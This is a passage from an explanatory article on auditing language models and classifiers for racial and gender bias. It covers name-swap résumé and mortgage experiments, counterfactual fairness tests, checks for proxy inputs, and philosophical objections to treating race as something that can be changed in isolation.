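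In these disguised rankings, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as the effect of any group. In an audit that always listed white candidates first, this could look like racial bias.

Vohra and Ravikiran found a similar error in one of their own checks. Changing the wording of the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points relative to white applicants. But in that part of the experiment, the Black names were on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01 points.

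Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, show that the measured disparity also depends on which answers are allowed. They asked nine models to choose between pairs of résumés. When the models had to pick a winner, a minority group's selection rate appeared to be 0.39 times that of Anglo applicants. When the models could declare a tie, most did so at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared.

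### Race in mortgage applications

Audits of lending have found larger gaps, mostly in older models. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, 2024) took real American mortgage applications, varied the credit score and the stated race, and collected recommendations from eight models. Their main model, GPT-4 Turbo, recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with the same average credit score. The gap was 13.3 points for applicants with low scores. The model also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants at average scores.

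These gaps probably didn't reflect real differences in risk, since Bowen and colleagues found no significant difference in delinquency between Black and white borrowers. An instruction to "use no bias" removed the approval gap and reduced the interest rate gap to 0.14 points. The researchers also found disparities when they signalled race only through the applicant's name or city.

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which the recommended interest rate depended on the stated race for 23% of simulated applicants. The gaps were generally larger and more frequent when the model received only a credit score and race, without further details of the loan.

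### Testing a classifier by querying it

An auditor who can query a classifier can test individual cases instead of relying on averages. In *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine a regulator who can submit any application to a bank's system. The bank must reveal which inputs the system uses and how it computes them from the applicant's data, but can keep the rest secret. The system is fair if, for every possible applicant, changing the sensitive data while holding the allowed inputs fixed doesn't change the decision.

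This definition doesn't involve probabilities, so a classifier fails it if changing the protected attribute changes even one decision. The college that admitted men on heads and women on tails would fail, because a regulator who submitted the same application twice with the same toss, changing only the applicant's sex, would get different decisions.

Allowing an input can make a fair system unfair. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, the system records a low salary and low impulsivity for every woman, and a high salary and high impulsivity for every man. It approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, so it approves everyone. With no allowed inputs, changing an applicant's sex changes both values but never the decision, so the system is fair. If the regulator allows salary, the test must keep a woman's salary low while changing her sex. Her impulsivity becomes high, so the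 system refuses her the loan and is no longer fair.

Checking every possible applicant could take far too long, since 1,000 yes-or-no inputs have 2^1000 combinations. Chockler and Halpern prove that the general problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A regulator can instead check a sample of real applicants. With two sexes and five racial groups, each applicant requires ten queries, one for each combination of sex and race.

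In *Testing for Causal Fairness*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) present a test that allows small differences. It changes the sensitive input, keeps the others fixed, and uses kernels to measure how far the distribution of outputs moves, on a scale from 0 to 1. The test rejects fairness only if the distance exceeds a chosen tolerance by more than chance can explain. An auditor may not want to call a model unfair, for example, if it gives men's photographs an average rating of 73% and women's 73.5%. But because the test compares whole distributions, it can miss changes that cancel out, as Joshi's test of switched race did.

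Some programs test a classifier's fairness by generating pairs of applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature and looking for pairs that receive different predictions. Du and Chen (2025) extend these programs in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*. Their method, CausalFT, learns a causal graph from the training data and finds the feature that the sensitive one affects most strongly. It then lets both features differ within a pair. If the sensitive feature is age, for instance, the second might be marital status. CausalFT improved the existing programs' results in 1,209 of 1,296 test cases, and in some it found hundreds more failures.

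Some of this improvement may come from the broader definition of a failure. If two people differ in both age and marital status, their predictions may differ only because of marital status, and that is not a failure if marital status is an allowed variable. The choice of the second feature also depends on LiNGAM, the discovery algorithm that recovered the correct graph in earlier simulations only when its noise assumption was true.

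### What changing one input misses

A classifier that never receives the sensitive attribute passes any test that changes only that attribute, even if it relies on proxies such as first names. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a bank that uses applicants' social media posts to learn which religious holidays they celebrate, and changing an applicant's recorded religion does not change those posts.

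They therefore add a separate check on the inputs. For a sensitive attribute A, an input N that is not allowed and a set of allowed inputs W, it requires

|P(A = a | W = w) − P(A = a | N = n, W = w)| / sd(A) < ε,

where sd(A) is the standard deviation of A and ε is a tolerance. This is an approximate version of A ⊥ N | W. At low incomes, 75% of the lender's borrowers are women. If the name Maria raises that to 100%, the left side is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, which would exceed any strict tolerance. The regulator must check inputs in combination as well as one at a time, because two inputs may reveal a person's sex only together.

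The regulator must also check how the bank computes its allowed inputs. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a bank converts salaries into its own units and sets the last digit to 0 for men and 1 for women. A salary of 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321. The system can then use this allowed input to base every decision on sex.

Removing names and other obvious fields from a résumé may not hide the candidate's ethnic background. Chen and Xiao wrote 620 résumés without names, all with the same declared language, and varied only a short section on activities and interests. Models identified the intended ethnic background 76% of the time on average. With only subtle clues, accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% across models. A model that can infer a candidate's background does not necessarily use it, and Chen and Xiao found no detectable effect on shortlisting. However, most of the models shortlisted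 every candidate, which left little room for an effect to appear.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) examines an online lender's loan records and finds that its pricing algorithm, though neutral on its face, produced racial and gender disparities. A model that used race and gender could have reduced these disparities, but American law would treat that use as discrimination.

In the red car example, changing only the driver's race gives the wrong answer for both insurers. The insurer that unfairly prices by car colour alone passes, while the one that fairly corrects for race fails because its prices change. Both would fail the check for proxies, since both use car colour.

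Changing one input also leaves unchanged everything the attribute would have affected earlier in a person's life. Changing "woman" to "man" on an application would never alter a decision by the lender's original classifier, even though that classifier is not counterfactually fair. Fu and colleagues apply the name "counterfactual fairness" to a test that holds the other inputs fixed and so can detect only the direct effect.

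Correspondence studies give applicants equal résumés by design, so they also cannot detect discrimination that kept some people from acquiring equal qualifications.

### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

A deeper objection is that these experiments rest on a misunderstanding of what race and sex are. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2019 that counterfactual accounts of discrimination treat race like a drug in a clinical trial, which a researcher can give or withhold while everything else about a person stays the same. On Kohler-Hausmann's view, race is a social category, made up partly of how a society treats people and the meanings it attaches to them. It is unclear in what sense a person's race could change without any change in these, and if they all changed, it would be hard to say that everything else had stayed the same.

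Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart argued in 2021 that machine learning researchers need to explain what race and gender are, and what it would mean to change them, before asking what a model would have predicted if a person's race or gender had been different.

The objection also raises doubts about whether résumés that differ only in the applicant's name are equivalent. An employer may judge the same neighbourhood or college differently depending on the name, and researchers have to decide whether that difference is part of what the experiment should measure.

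The usual defense of these experiments is that they change only a signal of race, such as the name on an application, so researchers need not settle what race is. Bertrand and Mullainathan say that, strictly speaking, their results concern how racially distinctive a name sounds. Kline and colleagues add that an employer who lets an applicant's perceived race influence the decision violates American civil rights law on its face.

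This reply works well if the question is whether an employer or a model responds to a name. Concluding that they respond to race requires a further step, because a name can also suggest social class, age or foreign origin. Bertrand and Mullainathan measured class by the education of mothers who gave their children each name, and found little relationship between this measure and callback rates. That makes class a less likely explanation in their study, but Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their own design cannot separate race from class.

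Even with a perfect measure of class, researchers could disagree about whether to control for it. If employers assume that Black applicants are poor, one researcher may treat the assumption as a confounder to remove, while another may regard it as a typical form of racial discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann's argument is strongest here, because the choice depends on a view of what race is and which treatment is wrong, and researchers cannot get that view from randomising names.

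The size of an effect also depends on which signal of race the experiment changes. Distinctive names do not represent the many Black applicants whose names employers would not associate with any race, and some employers may not notice the name at all. A model's output might change with dialect or stated race but not with names. A null result for names therefore applies only to names, and a gap found with stated race may not occur in a system whose input never states race.

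The reply does not help with counterfactual fairness, because changing a woman's application cannot show what education and income she would have had as a man. An auditor still needs a full causal model to estimate those.
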